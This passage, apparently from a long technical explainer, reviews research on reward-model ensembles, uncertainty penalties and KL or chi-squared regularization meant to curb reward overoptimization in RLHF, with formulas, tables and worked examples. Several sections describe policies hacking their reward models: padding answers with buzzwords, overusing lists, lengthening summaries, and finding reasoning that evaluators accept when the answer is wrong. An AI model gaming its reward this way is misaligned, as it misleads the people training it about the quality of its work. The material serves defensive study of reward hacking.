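For response B with β = 1, the adversary puts a combined 74% of the weight on the two scores of 0.5 and less than 1% on the score of 5. This lowers the average from 2.0 to 0.71. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.41 gives a cautious reward of 1.12.

The mean rule appears when β is very large. With μ for the mean, v for the variance and κ₃ for the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the scores are, the formula expands to

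r̃ = μ − v/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Every term after the first vanishes as β grows, because a larger β keeps the adversary closer to p. If p is a normal distribution, the series stops after the variance term, which gives the variance rule exactly, with λ = 1/(2β).

For the minimum rule, take the lowest score r_min out of the average over k models:

r̃ = r_min − β log[ (1/k) Σ e^(−(r_i − r_min)/β) ]

The bracketed term is between 1/k and 1, so r̃ lies between r_min and r_min + β log k. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches r_min.

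For B, the full formula and the variance rule agree when β is large and then come apart:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Full formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.59 | −13.5 |

In the last two rows, the variance rule gives B less than 0.5, its lowest score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. This happens because variance grows with the square of the spread. If the scores move twice as far from their mean, the lowest one falls twice as far below it, but the penalty quadruples. Variance also counts a score far above the mean as heavily as one far below it, and most of B's variance comes from the single model that gave it 5.

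For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the adversary's β equal to the KL weight in the training objective, so that λ needs no tuning, though they note that the two play different roles and need not be equal. PPO runs often use a KL weight around 0.01, which would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the value Coste and colleagues preferred for best-of-N. With λ that large and scores that differ by whole points, the full formula gives almost the same result as the minimum rule, and the variance rule is no longer a usable approximation to the full formula.

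The derivation also doesn't prove that uncertainty should lower a reward, because the penalty comes entirely from assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues assume one to prevent reward hacking. When they start from a Bayesian view of RLHF in the same paper and average over the unknown reward without an adversary, they get +β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean. For B at β = 1, it is 3.55.

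### Five scores are a small sample

An ensemble's variance is itself an estimate. If the scores are k independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the sample variance, relative to the true variance, is

√(2/(k − 1))

With five models this is √0.5, or about 71%. It is 100% with three models and 47% with ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 models.

Errors this large matter more once a policy searches for high scores. The variance estimated from five draws is less than half the true variance for about one response in four, and less than a tenth for 1.8%. If the draws were independent from one response to the next, a best-of-12,500 search would include about 220 responses in that last group. The variance rule would hardly penalize them, so the search would tend to select them, much as the greedy method selects responses with overestimated rewards. Real reward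 models make similar errors on similar responses, so the actual number could be quite different.

Despite this error, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms of the series are even harder to estimate. Applying the full formula directly to five scores has the opposite weakness. The result can't fall below the lowest score, but on average it is less cautious than the result from the true distribution would be. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show which error does more harm in training.

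### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members. The setup followed that of Gao and colleagues, with 46,000 pairs of responses and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. Coste and colleagues tested both clean labels and 25% label noise.

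Validation loss did not predict which individual members would overoptimize. Among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer could not have avoided overoptimization by picking the member that performed best on held-out comparisons.

With best-of-N and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Of the three, only the mean rule overoptimized when the labels were noisy. But the search stopped at 12,500 samples, a range in which overoptimization was hard to detect with clean labels, so these runs provide little evidence about stronger optimization.

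Percentages of a gold score also depend on where its zero lies, which is a matter of convention. Win rates avoid this problem. The following table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an ensemble's final output beat a single model's according to the gold model, with noisy labels:

| Method | Size of each reward model | Mean rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7M | 57.7 | 61.3 |
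| Best-of-N | 44M | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-N | 1.3B | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO | 7M | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO | 1.3B | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-N, most of the gain came from averaging five models, and the penalty added 0.4 to 3.6 points. The penalty added more in PPO, 8 points with the smallest reward models and 7 with the largest, though the PPO figures varied by 3 or 4 points depending on which single model was the opponent.

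PPO ran for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. With a KL weight of 0.01, both stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL weight of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. When labels were noisy, the mean rule did best with a KL weight of 0.1. One experiment with noisy labels continued to 10,000 steps with a KL weight of 0.01, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

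The best PPO results therefore combined the two approaches. The preference data in this setup came from the starting policy, so a KL penalty also kept the policy near the data. The ensemble did not replace the KL penalty, but it allowed the penalty to be much weaker.

With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when PPO maximized their mean, but only to about 1.2 times under the variance rule with λ = 0.1, as the method predicts. The results were not sensitive to λ within a reasonable range. An ensemble of four models did noticeably better than one of three, but adding a fifth made little difference.

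Coste and colleagues include sample answers to a question about the closest airport to Seattle. A policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The variance rule's answer was more orderly, but it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

### A less favorable test

More recent results are mixed. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the variance rule with plain training on Reddit summaries and on general instructions. They trained with Dr.GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The numbers are win rates against reference responses, in percent, with a larger model as judge:

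| Task and policy | Before training | Plain training | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

On instructions, plain training left the policy worse than it started, while the variance rule roughly preserved the starting quality. On summaries, plain training improved the policy, but adding the penalty removed some or all of the gain.

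The ensemble itself may be part of the explanation. Ono and colleagues used three members, each smaller than the single model, to keep the total number of parameters comparable. A developer with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off, whereas Coste and colleagues compared one model with five of the same size. But using larger members did not fix the poor result in the Pythia 1B run. Four of the six results for the variance rule come from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little, though the 25-point loss with Pythia 2.8B is harder to dismiss.

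### Cheaper ensembles

Training and running five reward models takes five times the computation and memory of one. This is tolerable at 44 million parameters but burdensome at several billion, so developers have looked for ways to have the models share most of the network.

The simplest design gives one network several final layers, or heads, that each output a score. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter network with three separate models of that size, using the minimum rule in both cases. The policy also had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Both ensembles avoided the decline that a single reward model produced over 15 epochs of PPO, and they reached similar gold scores. The shared version needed one epoch of reward training instead of three. But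 its heads all read the same features, so none of them can detect a flaw in a response that the network does not represent.

Another design uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. Each ensemble member has its own small matrices and shares everything else. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) considers these ensembles because training models independently can require too much computation. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA members were more effective against reward hacking than separate heads in a comparison of the two designs.

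LoRA ensemble members can still be too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, measured the disagreement among five members as a policy moved away from its starting point. Disagreement rose sharply as KL went from 0 to 50, while the responses were still good, so it barely distinguished those responses from the overoptimized ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. Zhai and colleagues then added a term to the reward models' training that makes the members' matrices more different by maximizing the nuclear norm (the sum of singular values) of the combined matrices, which is larger when the members are less redundant. With this term, disagreement rose gradually as optimization continued.

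To build their ensemble, Zhai and colleagues trained only 1.25% as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model contains. They subtract the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores, rather than the variance, and also keep a KL penalty. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so its weight can stay the same if all the scores double. On a summarization task with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, maximizing the ensemble's mean led to clear overoptimization, and subtracting the standard deviation eliminated it across four seeds. It also lowered the proxy score, which Zhai and colleagues think may reflect less exploration of unfamiliar outputs, including good ones. They list excessive caution about good responses close to the data as a limitation.

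### Predicting a distribution

A single reward model can also output its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, which outputs the mean m and standard deviation s of a normal distribution over the reward instead of a single score. The difference in reward between two responses is then normal with mean m₁ − m₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², and the predicted chance that raters prefer the first is the average of σ(z) over draws z from that distribution.

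Such a model can learn its spread s from ordinary comparisons. A wider spread moves the predicted probability toward 50%, which raises the loss on pairs the model ranks correctly and lowers it on pairs it ranks wrongly. Training therefore favors a small s on correctly ranked pairs and a large s on the others. However, the code in the paper's appendix averages log σ(z) over the draws instead of taking the log of the average. Because log σ is concave, averaging this way favors a smaller spread for every pair. If the experiments used this code, the learned spread cannot have arisen in the way the paper explains.

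PURM does not subtract s directly. Sun and colleagues argue that a spread of 10 is harmless if other responses' rewards are thousands of points away, while a spread of 1 matters if they are one point away. They measure the overlap between two reward distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distributions that barely meet:

BC = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

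The penalty is λ times a response's average overlap with up to 10,000 recent ones.

This creates an incentive to produce outliers. Suppose every response has a spread of 1 and most have a mean near 0. A typical response then has an overlap near 1. A response with a mean of 6 has an overlap of only 0.01 with the rest, so its penalty is almost zero, even though a score far above all the others is a common sign of reward hacking. The penalty for such a response is large only if the model also gives it a wide spread.

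PURM still did better than the alternatives Sun and colleagues tried. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on half of a collection of public preference data and used a model trained on the other half as a stand-in for true quality. The policy had 3 billion parameters. With a standard reward model, or with a multi-headed one that takes the lowest score into account, quality began to collapse after about 1,500 steps of PPO. Using five separate reward models, or adding artificial training pairs, delayed the collapse slightly. PURM delayed it to about 3,000 steps, and quality reached a higher peak.

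Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty. With λ = 0, PURM did only slightly better than the standard model. The main result used λ = 10, and with λ = 100 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The penalty did not prevent the collapse, however. The model used to measure true quality also learned from the same kind of data as the proxy, so it may have missed errors the two models shared.

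### Changing the update instead of the reward

Uncertainty can also affect how strongly a policy responds to a score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much each response's probability rises or falls. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average to 9. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15, and the long one gets +1.66.

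Their method, UARM, trains a reward model on numerical ratings to predict several quantiles of the rating a response would get. The median serves as the reward. A held-out fifth of the training data determines how wide an interval around it must be to contain at least 90% of actual ratings. UARM converts the width of response i's interval into a noise variance N_i. It also estimates the variance S of the true rewards in the group, by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the scores. The new advantage is

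[S / (S + N_i)] · (r_i − group average) / √S

The factor in brackets is near one for a confident score and near zero for a very uncertain one. In the example, the padded answer would lose nearly all its influence. But the formula still uses the ordinary group average of 9, so the good answer stays below average and training makes it less probable.

Reweighting limits how much an uncertain response's own score can raise or lower its probability, whereas a subtracted penalty pushes the policy away from that response. Reweighting is therefore also not pessimism in the sense of the offline theory.

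Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates by checking how well each method predicted ratings on the half of the test set where it was most confident. UARM explained 54% of the variation on the HelpSteer dataset, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. An ordinary deep ensemble explained 40%, 63% and 88%, and the strongest baseline on each dataset explained 53%, 77% and 95.5%. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they don't train a policy in the reported experiments and leave broader tests of policy training to future work. The 90% guarantee also assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, which stops being true as a policy moves away from its data.

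Banerjee and Gopalan instead use the ensemble's variance to limit how far the policy may move. They multiply the log ratio in the KL constraint by the variance of each response's reward, so changing the probability of an uncertain response counts more toward the limit. In a simulation where some rewards were much more uncertain than others, this left the average return unchanged at 4.64 but cut its standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.04, lowering the risk of a bad outcome. When all the rewards were about equally uncertain, the weighted and unweighted constraints gave similar results.

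Ono and colleagues' own method reweights the update too. It gives less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model's final layer would move its score from one side of the group's average to the other. On summaries with Pythia 1B and a KL weight of 0.01, this raised the win rate to 60%, compared with 21% for plain training. When they lowered the KL weight to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with both methods.

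## When all the reward models make the same mistake

An uncertainty penalty works only if the reward models disagree where their scores are wrong. But the members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons and start from the same pretrained network, so they tend to extrapolate in the same way. All five models made a shared error of this kind in the earlier example, when they overrated response C by more than three points.

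### Why more members stop helping

Suppose each member's error on a response has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each covariance being ρσ², divided by k²:

variance of the average error = σ² · [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/k, so adding members can make it arbitrarily small. With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505σ². Adding more can never bring it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of members, k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ, or two when ρ = 0.5.

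Each member's error can be split into a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks only the individual part. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it doesn't add to their disagreement, and the expected variance among the scores is (1 − ρ)σ². With ρ = 0.9, the variance among five members' scores is a tenth of what it would be with independent errors, so the ensemble looks more certain. However, its average score is less accurate, with an error variance of 0.92σ² instead of 0.2σ².

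Changing the formula for combining the scores can't solve this. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If a response's true quality were three points lower and every member's error three points higher, all the scores would be the same. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

Sampling more responses increases the harm from the error that the reward models share. If the error in their average reward has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-N overstates the quality of its chosen response by at most √(2v log N) on average. For N = 12,500 and an error standard deviation of σ = 1 for each model, this limit is 4.3 points for one model and 1.9 for five with independent errors. If the correlation between models' errors is ρ = 0.5, the limit is 3.4 for five models and 3.1 for an unlimited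 number.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for policies trained with a KL penalty. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score approaches the quality of one trained on the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer in quality to one trained on the biased average.

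### Ensembles from five pretraining runs

The members of most ensembles differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretraining the members separately would make them differ more. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A pretraining ensemble takes its five members from different pretraining runs, while a fine-tuning ensemble takes all five from the same run.

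The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. On held-out data, the 25 models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

The reward models differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.2 points above a random summary. The average gain was 2.0 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.7 points when scored by models from other runs. Two models from different runs chose the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two from the same run.

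The next table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger T5 reward model scored the best-of-N output above one from the starting policy. N was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue. Both ensembles use the mean rule except in the last column, which subtracts the standard deviation from the mean.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble | Pretraining ensemble with penalty |
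|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Reddit summaries | 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Dialogue | 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Dialogue | 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Dialogue | 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Pretraining ensembles did best throughout, but the gain came from averaging. The penalty lowered the win rate in five of the six rows.

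Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point. These are the judge's average scores for dialogue with the smallest reward models, where a lower KL weight means stronger optimization:

| KL weight | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble | Pretraining ensemble with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
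| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

The pretraining ensemble delayed overoptimization but did not stop it, and the penalty made the final drop worse. With the two larger sizes, the pretraining ensemble's score kept rising over the range of KL weights tested. On news summaries, ensembles helped only slightly, and the type of ensemble made little difference.

These scores may be too high, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, as the judge. The ensembles still did better, but more of the policies trained with reinforcement learning got worse as KL increased.

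### What the policies exploited

Eisenstein and colleagues found five behaviors that policies learned even when trained with a pretraining ensemble. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data had that format. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less useful.

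Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the data gave some support for rewarding length. The policies took that small preference far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can make the same extrapolation error.

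Overall, the reward models' rankings of the policy's Reddit summaries became less correlated as training went on, especially between models from different pretraining runs. An ensemble can therefore detect many individual errors and still miss a few habits that every member rewards. The evidence is weaker for lists. Only three of the five members produced the full rise in lists when used alone, so a penalty might have detected some disagreement there. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits only under the mean rule.

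### Later tests with more varied models

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data instead of a gold model's labels and were less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. Later experiments with more varied models support the less optimistic view.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. They asked four language models, from the Qwen3, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, whether each answer was correct and used the average log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward continued to rise. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. The Qwen3 evaluator was the policy itself, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.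 The experiment did not penalize disagreement among the evaluators.

Afrin and Shihab tested an uncertainty penalty by using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem, then checking the choices against the correct answers. On 120 test problems, choosing by mean reward gave a correct answer 12 times and choosing with the penalty did so 13 times, which is no meaningful difference. The full ensemble did slightly better than single models on average. The model that generated the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish the two rules.

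In an earlier test, they estimated that four reward models from several families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too low because they measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that independent noise in that model can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble.

### Why members must train independently

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found in *Why So Pessimistic?* that disagreement within an ensemble can also become misleading when all its members train toward the same target. They studied offline methods for control tasks that learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward from taking an action. The training target for this estimate is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next action. Many developers calculate one cautious target for the whole ensemble, such as the mean minus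 the standard deviation, and train every member toward it. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead gave each member its own target and applied the penalty only after combining the estimates.

Their analysis of very wide neural networks shows why the order matters. The uncertainty about one action depends on a weighted sum of the uncertainties about others, and some weights can be negative. Suppose the weights are 1 and −0.5, and the two uncertainties are independent with standard deviations of 1 and 3. With separate targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of the sum, √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. With a shared target, the method takes the standard deviations before weighting and adding them, which gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate, so a method meant to be cautious becomes optimistic. This happened for at least one action in 221 of 1,000 simulated datasets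 with linear models.

In a benchmark where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, an ensemble of 64 members with separate targets scored 73 and 71 out of 100 on the two datasets for the largest maze. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 40 and 48. Ensembles with shared targets failed at the maze tasks, although their code differed by only two lines. The ensemble with separate targets trained at 11% of the speed of a single network. An ensemble of 64 heads on one shared network trained at 88% of that speed, but it failed with most settings.

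Reward models learn from fixed labels rather than from their own estimates, so this failure can't occur in them. But anything that ties the ensemble members together, including shared layers, may still lead them to make the same mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues got good results from three heads on a shared network, so the harm from sharing layers probably depends on the task. Training the members separately doesn't make their errors independent if they still learn from the same data.

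Ghasemipour and colleagues found that even ensembles of separate networks sometimes needed a second safeguard, which lowered the value estimates for the policy's actions relative to those for actions in the data. This helped when the data came only from experts, because an ensemble trained without examples of bad actions has little basis for estimating their value.

### What calibration can tell a developer

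A developer might hope to check an ensemble's uncertainty before relying on it. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating that uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- a DPO-trained policy whose implicit reward is recalculated 20 times with random parts of its final features switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout
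- a single linear scoring layer on a frozen model, with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights

Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it. The accuracy test counts how often the preferred response scores higher, and treats a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the ranking score is

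CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

This formula gives a lot of credit for confidence. A model that ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 40 of the correct rankings and 5 of the wrong ones, scores 0.34. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about every pair scores 0.40, although its intervals give no sign of which 20 rankings are wrong. The score was designed partly for choosing which responses to have people label, and it is a less natural guide to penalizing rewards.

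Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, raters prefer the first response in about 70% of the pairs where it predicts 70%. *RewardUQ* groups pairs by predicted probability and averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. For intervals, it counts only cases where a group's observed frequency falls outside the average bound. An interval from 0 to 1 would always contain the observed frequency, so this measure is informative only alongside one that gives narrower intervals a better score.

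The tests used models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three training datasets and a separate benchmark, RewardBench. No method was best in every setting. Model size and the choice of starting model affected results most. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains from size tapered off, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Most methods were reasonably well calibrated.

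The advice to start from an existing reward model could conflict with the need for variety. If all 20 scoring networks use the features of one reward model, they may all inherit its mistakes. Held-out accuracy would improve, but shared errors would become harder to detect. *RewardUQ* did not train policies against its reward models, so it does not show whether this happens.

Good calibration on held-out pairs means that the probabilities are right on average for responses like those in the test. The guarantee for an uncertainty penalty requires each interval to be valid, which calibration does not establish. Calibration also may not carry over to the overrated responses that optimization tends to find.

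Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how far the proxy's accuracy falls on responses containing tokens that the preference data did not support. They collected responses from throughout RLHF training and paired each with one from the starting model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, about the same as on the ordinary test set. When they contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, a drop that testing on held-out pairs did not reveal.

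Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded preferences instead of yes-or-no labels, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference otherwise get the same label. This should improve calibration near the compared responses, but it adds no information about responses far from them.

### The cost of more variety

Varying the pretraining across reward models is the remedy for shared mistakes with the best direct evidence. It also takes a lot of compute, because an ensemble of five needs five pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters. Building reward models on existing language models from different developers takes less compute.

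Reward models from different developers may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8, so most of the excess had other causes. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different developers. The study tested multiple-choice answers, not reward scores, and some of the agreement could come from questions with an incorrect answer key, but the result is a reason to doubt that models from different developers make independent errors.

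Combining models can do worse than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

Another option is to train the members on different preference data. Splitting an existing dataset among them requires no new labels, but it weakens each member and leaves them all with the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues criticize a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues for this shared pretraining. The experiment trained one reward model on each half of a dataset and used the second model to check policies trained with the first, so the check may have understated overoptimization. New comparisons from different raters could correct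 a bias such as the preference for length in response E, but they cost money and help only if the new raters don't share the bias.

Using a larger reward model is an alternative to using a larger ensemble. On Reddit summaries, one 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% of best-of-64 comparisons, while a pretraining ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models won 85.0% with more parameters in total. The ensemble did better in dialogue, winning 79.2% of comparisons against 77.9% for the single model. It also did better after reinforcement learning on summaries with the weakest KL penalty, with an average score of 2.04 against 1.73. Neither choice is clearly better for a fixed budget, and Dai and colleagues consider larger reward models and datasets impractical in many real projects.

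A small amount of outside information may help more than adding another reward model to the ensemble. Rentschler and Roberts showed their evaluator the true answer on 10% of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable through long training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Developers can check answers in mathematics, but most requests for advice or writing have no answer to check. For those, Eisenstein and colleagues recommend measures of uncertainty that explicitly account for how far the outputs have moved from the preference data.

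## Penalizing distance from the reference model

The simplest way to account for distance from the reference model is to penalize it, as standard RLHF does with its KL term. The penalty needs no estimate of how wrong any score is. It acts as a soft support constraint, because the policy can still give any response that the reference model could, but the penalty rises as a response becomes more probable than under the reference model.

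The penalty measures a policy's distance from the reference model π_ref, while a reward model's accuracy depends on the data distribution μ. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the data only if π_ref and μ are similar.

### Small KL, poor coverage

KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, while the coverage coefficient C(π) averages the ratio. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so KL is at most log C(π). A policy with good coverage therefore has a small KL, but the converse need not hold.

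A dangerous change to the policy and a harmless one can have the same KL. The earlier example was a response that appears once in 100,000 draws from the reference model and scores five points too high. A policy that gives this response 3.2% of the time, and otherwise follows the reference model, has a KL of 0.22 nats and a C(π) of about 100. A policy that never gives a fifth of the reference model's responses, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, has the same KL but a C(π) of 1.25.

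A KL limit still offers some protection. If reward errors lie within a range of R points, Pinsker's inequality implies that moving from the reference model to the policy changes the average error by at most R√(KL/2). But the average error can never change by more than R, so this bound is uninformative from 2 nats onward, and PPO runs often go far beyond 2 nats.

### How far each penalty lets a probability grow

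With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for the estimated reward r̂ has the ratio

π(y) / π_ref(y) = exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. If one rare response has reward R and every other response has reward 0, Z is close to one and the rare response becomes about exp(R/β) times more probable than under the reference model.

The chi-squared divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so it penalizes the ratio directly. Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add it to the KL penalty with the same weight β. Write z for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Setting the derivative of this mixed objective to zero gives

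r̂(y) = β(z + log z) + λ

where λ is the same for every response to a prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratios average to one under the reference model, so at least one response has z ≤ 1, and z + log z is at most 1 for that response. Rewards differ by at most R, so z + log z is at most 1 + R/β for any other response. If z is above one, its logarithm is positive, and therefore

z ≤ 1 + R/β

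For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is about 22,000 and the mixed limit is 11. Halving β raises the KL limit to about 485 million and the mixed limit to 21.

The difference is even larger for the one-in-100,000 response, if it scores five points above all the others. With β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets the policy give that response almost every time. The mixed penalty limits its probability to 51 times its probability under the reference model, so the policy gives it at most about 0.05% of the time. The same limit would apply if the response really were five points better. Like a support constraint, the mixed penalty protects against an unseen response such as C but loses most of the benefit of one such as D.

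### Four responses and one wrong estimate

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible responses. One response is common and safe, with a reward of 0.5, and another is common and bad. The other two are rare, one excellent and one bad. The developer has n comparisons and considers only two reward functions, which differ in which rare response they score as excellent.

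With n = 100, each rare response has a probability of 0.005 under the reference model, so about 13% of datasets contain neither. Both reward functions fit such a dataset equally well, and training may select the wrong one.

Suppose it does, and β = 0.1. For the KL policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(r̂/0.1):

safe: 0.5 · e⁵ = 74.2
rare and good: 0.005 · e⁰ = 0.005
rare and bad: 0.005 · e¹⁰ = 110.1
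common and bad: 0.49 · e⁰ = 0.49

The total is 184.8, so the bad rare response gets 110.1/184.8, or 59.6%.

Solving for λ under the mixed penalty takes some trial and error. A reward difference of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 0.5/0.1 = 5 in z + log z. If we guess z = 1.868 for the safe response, its z + log z is 2.49. The bad rare response must then have z + log z = 7.49, so its ratio z is 5.74. The remaining two must have −2.51, which gives a ratio of 0.076. The resulting probabilities sum to one (0.934 + 0.029 + 0.037), so the guess was right.

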